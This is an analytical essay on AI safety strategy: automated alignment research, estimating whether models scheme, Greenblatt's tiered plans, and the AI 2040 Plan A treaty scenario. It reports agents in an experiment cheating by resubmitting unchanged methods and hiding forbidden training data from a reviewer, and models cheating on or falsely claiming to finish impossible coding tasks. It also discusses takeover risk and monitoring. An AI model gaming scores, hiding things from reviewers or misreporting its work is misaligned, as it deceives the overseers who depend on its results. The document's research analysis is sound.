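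- **Automated alignment researchers**, AI systems that do safety research at least as well as human experts.

A milestone is worth pursuing only if people are likely enough to reach it. Suppose the direct route has a 50% chance of ending safely. Reaching the milestone would raise that chance to 80%, but trying and failing would use up time and lower it to 30%. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of reaching the milestone is above 40%.

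The three milestones differ mainly in what makes them difficult. A pause needs agreement between rivals. Enhancing human researchers may take longer than building superintelligence. Automating alignment research needs no agreement and little extra time, because companies are building AI researchers anyway, but it means relying on AI systems before anyone has shown that they are trustworthy. It is also the only one of the three that researchers can already test.

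### What automated researchers can do

Some alignment failures are easy to measure, and agents have become good at reducing those. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten of them, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, saw the score and tried again. They could read each other's results, but they could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

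Each test measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closed 80% on the first and nothing on the second would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by mastering only one test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability were disqualified.

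For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that the choice of tests matters a lot.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. On all seven failures that these people worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had one attempt and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the best of many results is likely to be partly lucky. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest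 score would be about eight points too high. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher.

The agents mostly searched through known ideas. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on earlier published work. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so the search no longer seems to need much human direction.

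An automated alignment programme would have to use an existing model to align a stronger one, and one experiment came close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% in audits covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for so little data, although the early version had already had some alignment training and the audits cover only those ten failures. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, so an outside replication would be useful.

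Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent disguised forbidden training data from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests themselves.

Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors,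 who graded the results, rejected both.

Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may undervalue a different approach to it. But METR's staff reached a similar conclusion when they asked models to design new evaluations, although they judged the newest models to be close to useful. Automated researchers can therefore already help fix a fault once somebody has worked out how to measure it, but they are much worse at discovering which faults matter, which is a large part of alignment research.

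### Errors that nobody notices

Better agents might close that gap without making the results trustworthy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive them.

In one programme, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, then estimates the chance that the new generation is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new agents, which then help to align their successors. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance of ten sound handovers in a row would be about 60%.

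The estimate is hard to check because researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and judge how strong that evidence is. Capability research is easier to supervise because researchers can check whether a model solved the problem.

Planners can also make mistakes when combining evidence, by treating related tests as independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and that each of three tests passes every honest model and half of all schemers. If the tests are independent, only one schemer in eight passes all three, and the chance that a model which passes is scheming falls to 3%. If the tests all miss the same schemers, half of schemers pass all three, and the chance is 11%. Anyone who assumed independence in that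 case would underestimate the danger almost fourfold.

Such errors may be harder to find in work by AI than in work by people. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model miss the same errors, so one copy is a poor check on another. Obvious errors are already common on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

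Scientists have often been wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because the error harmed nobody while it lasted. But people might discover that a powerful model is misaligned only after deploying it, so step-by-step adjustment could fail.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to tasks that people can't easily supervise. They add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. A computer that can test one method in 30 minutes could test 144 methods in the time a single three-day test takes, so alignment research might progress more slowly than capability research even with equally good agents.

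Even so, automated alignment research is already worth using on faults that people can measure, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to extend it, such as breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. But a plan that hands the whole alignment problem to AI needs the AI's judgement to be reliable on the questions where people can't tell whether it is.

### Plans with many necessary conditions

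A plan that works only if eight things go right is weaker than it sounds. If each has a 90% chance of going right, independent of the others, the plan has a 43% chance of working (0.9⁸).

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 probably the best from any leading AI company, but criticizes it as "depth-first", meaning that it follows one route to the end. The essay lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. It contrasts this approach with "breadth-first" plans, which keep several routes open.

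Google's plan does cover more than one scenario. It relies on an early AI system to help align later ones, which can work if developers can align the early system, if they can easily spot misalignment in it, or if it is useful without being aligned. The plan also has two lines of defence: training a model not to pursue the wrong goals, and limiting the harm it can do if the training fails.

The table shows how much different kinds of breadth help when every condition has a 90% chance.

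| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One plan with eight conditions | 43% |
| Two such plans that share four of their conditions | 58% |
| Two such plans with nothing in common | 68% |
| One plan with an independent backup for each condition | 92% |

The last two rows use the same 16 parts, but backups help far more when they are added at every step. Two separate plans both fail if one part fails in each, whereas a plan with a backup at every step fails only if both parts of the same step fail. The essay recommends breadth within each component as well as between whole plans.

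Backups help this much only if they are independent. Pursuing several plans can also spread people too thinly. If dividing the work between two separate plans lowered each condition's chance from 90% to 80%, each plan would have a 17% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 31%, which is lower than if everyone had worked on a single plan. Some plans also undermine each other. A government that races to dominate AI will find it harder to persuade its rival to sign a treaty halting AI.

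Multiplying the odds of each condition can also make a plan look worse than it is, because when one condition holds, the others are often more likely to hold. A company careful enough to test its models honestly is probably careful enough to secure them. If the first of the eight conditions had a 90% chance, and each of the others had a 97% chance given that the earlier ones held, the plan would succeed 73% of the time. Someone who lists enough conditions and treats them as independent can make almost any plan look hopeless. The criticism of Google's plan is therefore a good reason to find the least likely condition and add a backup for it, but the number of conditions alone is weak evidence about the plan's chance of success.

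### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

A company can't use a plan that needs a treaty if no treaty exists. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), by a researcher at Redwood Research, therefore sets out different plans according to how hard the world is trying to reduce that risk. Its Plan A is a category of plans that includes the AI 2040 scenario of the same name.

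| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan A, developers could improve AI slowly and invest heavily in safety throughout. Under Plan C, a company would hurry to build AI systems it could trust to take over the remaining safety work, and the result might be makeshift. Under Plan D, a team would use the available models to do as much safety research as it could and prepare for a similar handover. Under Plan E, the most useful work is to increase political will.

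Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and he has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of that plan.

The overall risk also depends on how likely each world is. Suppose, to use invented odds, that worlds A and B are each 10% likely, C is 20% likely, D is 40% and E is 20%, and that the risks under B and C are 15% and 25%. With Greenblatt's original figures for the others, the overall risk is:

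0.1 × 7% + 0.1 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.4 × 45% + 0.2 × 75% = 40%

Worlds D and E account for 33 of those 40 percentage points. Even a perfect version of Plan A would reduce the total by less than one point, because the world it is meant for is unlikely and already fairly safe.

The events of 2026 resemble something between Plan C and Plan D. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of development time, more than a small team could have achieved alone, but Plan C calls for months. The White House accord falls well short of Plan B because it sets no limit on the pace of development.

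### Preparing for likely worlds or making better ones likelier

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. *Ten people on the inside* makes a similar case for planning around a company that talks about AI risk but where only ten employees take misalignment seriously. If powerful AI arrives soon, there may be no time for political will to grow beyond that.

The other strategy is to make a safer world more likely. With the same invented odds, research that reduced the risk under Plan D from 45% to 40% would lower the overall risk by two percentage points (0.4 × 5). Campaigners who shifted probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 0.38 points for each point shifted, so they would have to make Plan A about five points more likely to match the researchers. With Greenblatt's newer figure for Plan A, they would need a shift of nearly eight points. If they could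 only shift probability from Plan D to Plan C, they would need ten.

Whether to focus on preparation or persuasion depends on which change is easier to achieve, and there is little evidence on either. A small group can prepare without persuading anyone, but persuasion may be worthwhile because political will can change quickly. In early 2026, few people expected the head of a leading AI company to call for a slowdown that autumn. A plan that treats the odds of each future as fixed would leave out the possibility of such changes.

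In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's view that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. One practical reason is that governments tend to want detailed proposals suddenly after a crisis, when there is no time to write them. An existing treaty text or a tested way to inspect data centres would be far more useful then than in an average year.

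The two kinds of work also support each other. Technical staff who show that a current model deceives its users may build more political will than a campaign does, and a longer delay is more useful if researchers know how to use it. It seems reasonable for most technical researchers to prepare for worlds C and D, since their skills are useful there whatever governments do, and for people with political experience to work on moving the world towards A. Someone who could do either should probably ask which is more neglected.

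### How the plan of 2024 turned out

An earlier plan gives some idea of how well such reasoning survives events. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts published on LessWrong in April, reconstructs the strategy that its author thought the AI safety community was following in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. **Buy time**, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies to stop if their models became too dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to lead the race by many months and spend that lead on safety.
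2. **Build AI that can do useful research**, and find methods to align or control it. The methods didn't have to work on superintelligence, only on models that might double or triple the pace of research.
3. **Turn that research into technical and political solutions** for superintelligence.

The strategy's last two steps depended on the first, which was supposed to provide time for their AI research. The community did much of what the strategy called for, investing heavily in Anthropic, in tests for dangerous capabilities and in methods that worked on existing models. The third step received the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

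The first step went badly. The second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that voluntary promises by individual companies seem unlikely to hold. Most companies that followed Anthropic wrote weaker policies, and Anthropic then weakened its own. AI also progressed fast enough that nearly complete automation of coding by 2028 could not be ruled out, and the US government became openly hostile to "AI safety". Several ambitious research programmes, including attempts to fully understand how models work internally, had not produced large benefits.

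Other parts did better than expected. Improvised alignment methods worked fairly well on current models, and Anthropic looked more likely to gain and keep a lead. The strategy also assumed that AI might help mainly with tasks that are easy to specify and check. Experiments by Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues, published a few months later, fit that assumption closely.

The series also says that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic. This may help the company win, but it makes the remaining plans less independent. If Anthropic's leaders are wrong about an important question, its alignment research, safety policy and public advice could all go wrong together. One commenter called the claim about talent exaggerated because many safety organisations are separate from Anthropic, and another thought it plausible only for technical work.

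One person's quickly written retrospective is limited evidence about a whole field. A reader objected that the strategy belonged to the circle around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately worked on alternatives. Another reader questioned what "losing" means. The series defines it as the point after which disaster is likely and outside the community's control, but other people might still be able to prevent the disaster.

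Events in the months after April supported that last objection, since the pauses that did happen came from company leaders, not from the written promises the safety community had relied on.

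## AI 2040: Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is a detailed story of how the world could delay superintelligence until 2040. It relies on governments to slow development, not on promises by companies or the judgement of their leaders. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, whereas the group calls Plan A a recommendation. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the policies, but it thinks they would have the effects the story describes. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the group puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. The group thinks the most likely future is Plan D, in which companies carry on racing, at 25% to 50%.

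"AI 2040: Plan A" is written as a story because many AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail a plausible world where they succeed. In a story, readers, including critics, can see gaps and side effects that a list of principles hides.

*AI 2040: Plan A* aims to avoid two outcomes. The first is extinction caused by AI, which it considers 10% to 30% likely, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The second is that a company aligns its systems, and a handful of people then control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months. The plan therefore counts a seizure of power as a failure even if nobody loses control of the technology, which is why it spreads AI among dozens of companies instead of putting it in one careful project.

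### The deal of 2029

In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models, though people keep using existing ones. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the linchpin of the plan.

The pause in *Plan A* is short. According to Larsen (2026), the consortium quickly becomes confident that it can prevent the theft of model weights, and development resumes in January 2030. The members could stay paused for longer if they weren't confident, but the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether theft is preventable.

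This step is easy to reverse, because either government can leave and companies can start training again within days. But it does commit the governments to showing each other their AI projects. If the deal fails after a year, each side will know much more about the other's work, and both will find it harder to win support at home for a second deal.

### Finding the chips

Governments then have to trace the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that other countries can inspect. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau reads the whole scenario as an argument for a treaty on computing power.

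Suppose the world has chips equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100s and inspectors find 98.5% of them, leaving 1.5 million missing. A commenter on Zvi's introduction to the plan notes that the leading company in *AI 2027* used about 4 × 10²⁸ calculations to create Agent-5, its most advanced system. At 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second each, the missing chips could do that many in about ten months if one country held them all. If 30 owners held equal shares, each would need about 25 years. So to judge how safe they are, governments need to know whether the missing chips are together as well as what percentage inspectors have found.

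A small secret project would probably be slow. Larsen's best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relationship held for the next factor of ten, an acceleration that took a leading company one year would take a secret project with a hundredth of its chips 36 years, or 12 to 64 years using the ends of Larsen's range. He adds that the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains quite uncertain.

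Once the chips are in known places, other countries can destroy them. AI 2040 presents this as desirable and calls it "mutually assured compute destruction". It keeps AI development reversible, because each side could physically end the other's programme. But carrying out the threat would do more economic damage every year. In 2030 an attack on the data centres would destroy an important industry. By 2035, when AI does most of the work in the story, it would destroy most of the economy, and a government might hesitate so long that its rival stopped believing the threat.

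### Public research and protected weights

All AI research becomes public, so governments and outside scientists can see what every company is doing and companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* adds that companies would have to open up advanced models they now use only internally. Kokotajlo expects them to dislike this. Model weights stay protected because anyone who stole them could run or retrain a model outside the agreement.

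In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra supports making all research public, drawing on her experience running a long public assessment of risks at AI companies. Evaluators such as METR must currently explain in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is relevant to misalignment. If all research were public, regulators would find it far easier to decide what the rules should be and enforce them. Full transparency would also change redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic.

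A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication would also speed up the discovery of better algorithms. This is a serious problem, because a secret project can use published methods without revealing anything. The plan therefore calls for raising capability mainly by adding chips and holding back progress in algorithms. After five years, 1.5 million hidden chips would do the work of about 365 million if methods became three times as efficient each year, but only 3.7 million if efficiency improved by 20% a year.

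Publication is the least reversible of the early steps, because even if governments restore secrecy for new work, rivals will still know what they have already read.

People could also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. To limit this, the plan restricts and monitors the use of models in high-risk fields, but Larsen wants better ways to calculate how much someone could gain this way.

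### A ceiling that rises to human level

From 2030 to 2035, the consortium lets AI improve in stages until it matches the best human experts. Safety in these years depends mainly on containing and monitoring AI systems whose motives nobody can yet fully trust.

In the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of the work in 2035, and output grows by around 100% a year, ITmedia reports. World output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario's model, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's launch post. That averages about 70% a year. Growth would be faster if governments hadn't agreed to limit AI progress and robot production.

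Each rise in the ceiling is technically reversible because developers keep the older models, but it soon becomes economically irreversible. If the economy had been doubling every year, a government that returned to the AI of two years earlier might lose three quarters of its country's output. The consortium would need strong evidence of danger to do that, and in the early stages of a problem it would probably have only weak evidence. It therefore effectively has to decide on each stage before businesses reorganise around it.

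The plan also spreads chips and robot factories to other countries. This makes it harder for one government or company to dominate, but it gives inspectors more sites to watch.

### Stopping at the level of top experts

The ceiling then stays fixed from about 2035 to 2039. AI systems as good as the best human researchers work on alignment, aiming to train honest and altruistic AI reliably and to be able to verify the result. Larsen links to a section of the scenario that describes the pause as five centuries in five years, because so much else would be changing.

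This combines a pause with the milestone that Carlsmith calls automated alignment researchers. The deal gives these systems five years to work and lets the world's researchers check the results, whereas without it a company would have to use them in a hurry. But extra time doesn't by itself solve the problem that Bowkis and colleagues described, of errors that people can't detect and that similar AI systems share.

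The halt is the most valuable reversible step in the plan, because it leaves the choice about superintelligence open. Development is supposed to resume only when people are very confident in alignment, which happens in 2040 in the story but could take longer. In practice there would be pressure to resume in 2040, because companies and governments would have planned around that date. The AI systems would also be doing much of the research into whether they themselves were safe.

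### Handing over authority

From 2040 the consortium relaxes the limits, and AI systems check each new generation before it goes into use. People then transfer control of infrastructure and armed forces to AI, provided it has proved safe.

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, so their successors would have to abandon that rule, or at least interpret it very differently. Giving AI control of the police and the army would also be the hardest step to undo. While people control those forces, a government can dismiss an AI system that manages a power grid, but once AI controls them too, people can take power back only if the AI lets them.

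An aligned AI would let them, which is why the plan puts alignment first. But the safeguard is meant to protect against a mistaken judgement that the AI is aligned, and it works only if that judgement is right. A more cautious version could hand over infrastructure in 2040 and keep the armed forces under human command for another decade, though this would sacrifice some speed and competence. Little would be lost by waiting if the alignment work was sound, and people would still have some means of correcting the problem if it wasn't.

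### Why the authors would not go slower

Plan A is quick compared with the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which could last for decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) nevertheless presents the plan as a call to slow everything down.

The longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is to fail. One that runs from 2029 to 2040 has to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the chance of withdrawal would be 19%. An agreement lasting ten years longer would face five elections and a 41% chance of withdrawal. Suppose half of all withdrawals ended in disaster. Then, even if the extra ten years removed all risk from superintelligence, they would be worthwhile only if that risk would otherwise have been above about 14%.

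If factories made 100 million chips a year and smugglers diverted only one in a thousand, a secret project could collect a million chips in ten years, minus those that wore out.

Hardware also improves. If chips doubled in performance every two years, a project that needed 100,000 of them in 2029 would need about 3,100 in 2039, which would fit in a much smaller building and use far less electricity.

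The argument from decay is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone cheating. The other two are less certain, since inspectors also get better with practice. In the scenario, lie detectors and new methods for checking AI systems have made people very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. If that is right, delay eventually helps inspectors more than cheaters, and the case against waiting until 2045 is weaker than the case against waiting in 2032.

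### The other plans

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond. The plans' letters resemble those in Greenblatt's list, but here they stand for strategies instead of levels of political will.

| Plan | What the United States does | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and raises the ceiling slowly | A longer halt, or any of the other plans if the deal collapses |
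| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead | A deal, but with a much more hostile partner |
| C | Spends its existing lead on safety | A deal, while the lead lasts |
| D | Lets companies race | Very little once superintelligence exists |
| S | Halts nearly all frontier development | Plan A later, if the halt holds |

Under Plan B, if China were nine months behind and sabotage halved its speed, it would need 18 months to catch up. Those nine extra months are a small gain compared with ten years, and the attempt could start a war. Plan B is one-sided, and China would have every reason to respond with sabotage of its own. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* instead sets out an argument about two countries restraining each other, close to the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states prepare to sabotage each other's projects under clear rules for escalation. Trying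 a deal first also keeps sabotage available, whereas starting with sabotage may end the chance of a deal.

Larsen describes Plan S as a halt of at least a few years, which might end when people have made enough progress on alignment, can detect lies reliably, or have found ways to increase human intelligence or copy human minds into computers. AI 2040 considers Plan S far better than Plans B, C and D but prefers Plan A, mainly because a halt would have to last longer and would give countries fewer benefits for staying in.

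That last point seems important because, under Plan A, people who keep to the deal become richer every year and would lose something by leaving. Under Plan S, they give up gains in return for safety, which is harder to notice. But a halt is simpler, because inspectors who find a large training run know that somebody has broken the rules, and nobody has to decide whether a model is slightly above or below the ceiling.

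Larsen lists three more plans that he thinks might compete with Plan A:

- **Domestic regulation first.** The United States slows its own companies enough to make a takeover by AI unlikely, and seeks a deal later if other countries don't do the same.
- **Arms control for chips.** Countries limit how many chips they own or make, as they once limited missiles.
- **One international project.** It develops the most advanced AI, and everyone else has to stay well behind.

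He would also like to see a version of Plan A that restricts chips more and algorithms less. This would answer Davidson's "dry tinder" objection and be easier to enforce, but better algorithms would make every hidden chip more useful. Nobody has worked out any of these alternatives in as much detail as Plan A, so it is too early to say that Plan A is the best option. AI 2040 claims only that it is the "least bad plan" its authors know.

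### Whether governments would agree

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Commenters in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubt that a text with so many strange ideas could persuade an ordinary politician. Others reply that politicians' staff will read it, and that it may lead governments to ask its authors for advice.

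Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting on the launch post, objects more specifically to the scenario's assumption that by 2028 American leaders will accept that AI is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. He thinks a typical presidential candidate would find this absurd. He also asks why the government in the scenario never takes over the AI companies, since it has legal powers to do so, voters dislike the companies, and a government that believed superintelligence was coming would be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

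The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI, which partly answers the first objection, but this has produced little cooperation so far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the two countries' channel for reporting serious AI incidents was still not working, and officials had to contact each other directly. The same week, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokesperson responded that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI. A deal under which each side could destroy the other's chips would require far more cooperation than this.

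Tóth's question about nationalisation is harder to dismiss. A government takeover would undo the plan's main protection against concentrated power, and it becomes more tempting as AI becomes more useful to the military.

Zvi replies to the charge that the plan will never happen with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to find an alternative. That is a fair reply to critics who have none, but it does not make the plan more likely. AI 2040: Plan A puts the odds at 3% to 15%, which concedes most of the objection. According to tportal's account of a Washington Post interview, Kokotajlo said that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then.

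### Whether anyone could enforce it

A breakthrough in algorithms could let a secret project succeed with very few chips. According to the reply to the commenter under Zvi's introduction, sudden jumps that work with far less computing power have been rare, and nothing in Plan A would make them more common. This is reasonable for the first few years, but less convincing for the late 2030s, when millions of AI systems at the level of top experts would be available and some of their users might not keep to approved topics.

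A small violation of the limit on robots would grow, because robots can build factories that make more robots. If the permitted stock doubled every 12 months and a cheating country's doubled every nine, that country would have twice as many robots as allowed after three years. But this kind of cheating is easier to detect than a new training method, because it needs mines, factories and power stations that satellites can see.

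Lie detection would be useful where physical inspection fails. Suppose inspectors question 10,000 researchers and officials, 100 of whom know about a secret project and lie about it. A test that catches 90% of liars and wrongly accuses 1% of honest people would flag 90 liars and 99 honest people, which is accurate enough to tell inspectors where to look. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it would flag 990 honest people, and the 90 liars would be hard to find among them. A government could also keep everyone who knew about the project away from the interviews, or train them to beat the test.

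No lie-detection method in use today is close to that accurate, so a plan that needs such accuracy depends on an invention. The invention would also be dangerous, because rulers who could reliably detect lies could find every disloyal official and dissident, which past dictatorships could never do. Unlike an inspection regime, the technology would remain if the deal ended.

Some critics think the plan's weakest point is that inspectors can count chips and read code but can't confirm how people or AI systems will behave once they have more power. The plan's best answer is to involve many companies, many countries and public research, so that it doesn't rely on any one party. That works until 2040, but after the transfer of authority the plan depends on how well people can verify an AI system's character, which is its least developed part.

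### Work and income

By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. The government pays everyone, including those still working, a "Citizen's Dividend" out of income from AI and robots. In 2035 the dividend is about $1 million per person a year.

Paying that to 340 million people would cost $340 trillion, about eleven times what the country now produces in a year. The economy would have to double at least three or four times to afford it, even if all output went to the dividend. The dividend is therefore plausible only if the growth forecast is. Even if output grew tenfold, the dividend would have to be far smaller.

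The main difficulty might be political rather than financial. An Astral Codex Ten reader points out that gradual disempowerment and extreme concentration of power remain possible even without superintelligence. Plan A delays superintelligence but brings forward the situation Kulveit and colleagues worry about, in which the state no longer needs its citizens to work. A later government could reduce the dividend or attach conditions to it. Putting the dividend in a constitution would help, as long as elections and courts still worked. Plan A treats this as one of its less certain parts. Larsen says that American governance is further outside the authors' expertise and asks others for better proposals.

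### Too slow or too fast

Critics who find the plan too slow say it would needlessly delay inventions while other problems, such as falling birth rates, get worse. At the death rate Bostrom uses, postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 could mean more than 600 million deaths that it might have prevented. But this overstates the harm from Plan A, because AI at the level of top experts would be doing medical research from 2035, and weaker systems would be helping before that. The economy would also double every year under the plan, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that the authors are "not exactly de-growthers".

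Others think it is too fast. The commenter under Zvi's introduction notes that in *AI 2027* an AI system solved its own version of the alignment problem in two months, doing the equivalent of ten years' work. If progress can be that quick, five years of research by expert-level AI might produce superintelligence long before 2040, regardless of the rules. The ceiling is supposed to prevent this by barring AI from research into its own capabilities. That ban is hard to enforce because alignment researchers need to understand how models learn, and the same knowledge helps to build better ones.

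A related criticism is that the plan too readily assumes an abrupt takeoff. The Astral Codex Ten reader wanted more about a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls. The strict controls would then have serious drawbacks and prevent little, although governments could relax them. The favourable review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests treating the speed of progress as an assumption to revise if reality turns out differently. It also expects the real future to be harder to understand than the story, which it describes as halfway between science fiction and a draft treaty.

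Zvi thinks that getting opposite complaints is a sign the scenario gets something right. This is weak evidence, because even an extreme plan would draw complaints from both sides if some critics wanted something more extreme. His better reply is that going slower would be preferable if it were possible, so the disagreement is about how long a deal can last.

### Changes since July

The authors have not published a new version of the scenario. Timewell reports that they released tentative proposals for American regulation in August and a one-page summary of their policies in September, and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The August proposals suit the strategy of regulating at home first, which can begin without an agreement with China.

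The timetable may be the most outdated part of the plan. In the story, governments act in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have become superintelligent. If Kokotajlo is right to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, the deal would come two years too late, and governments would have only months to set up the registers and inspections the plan assumes.
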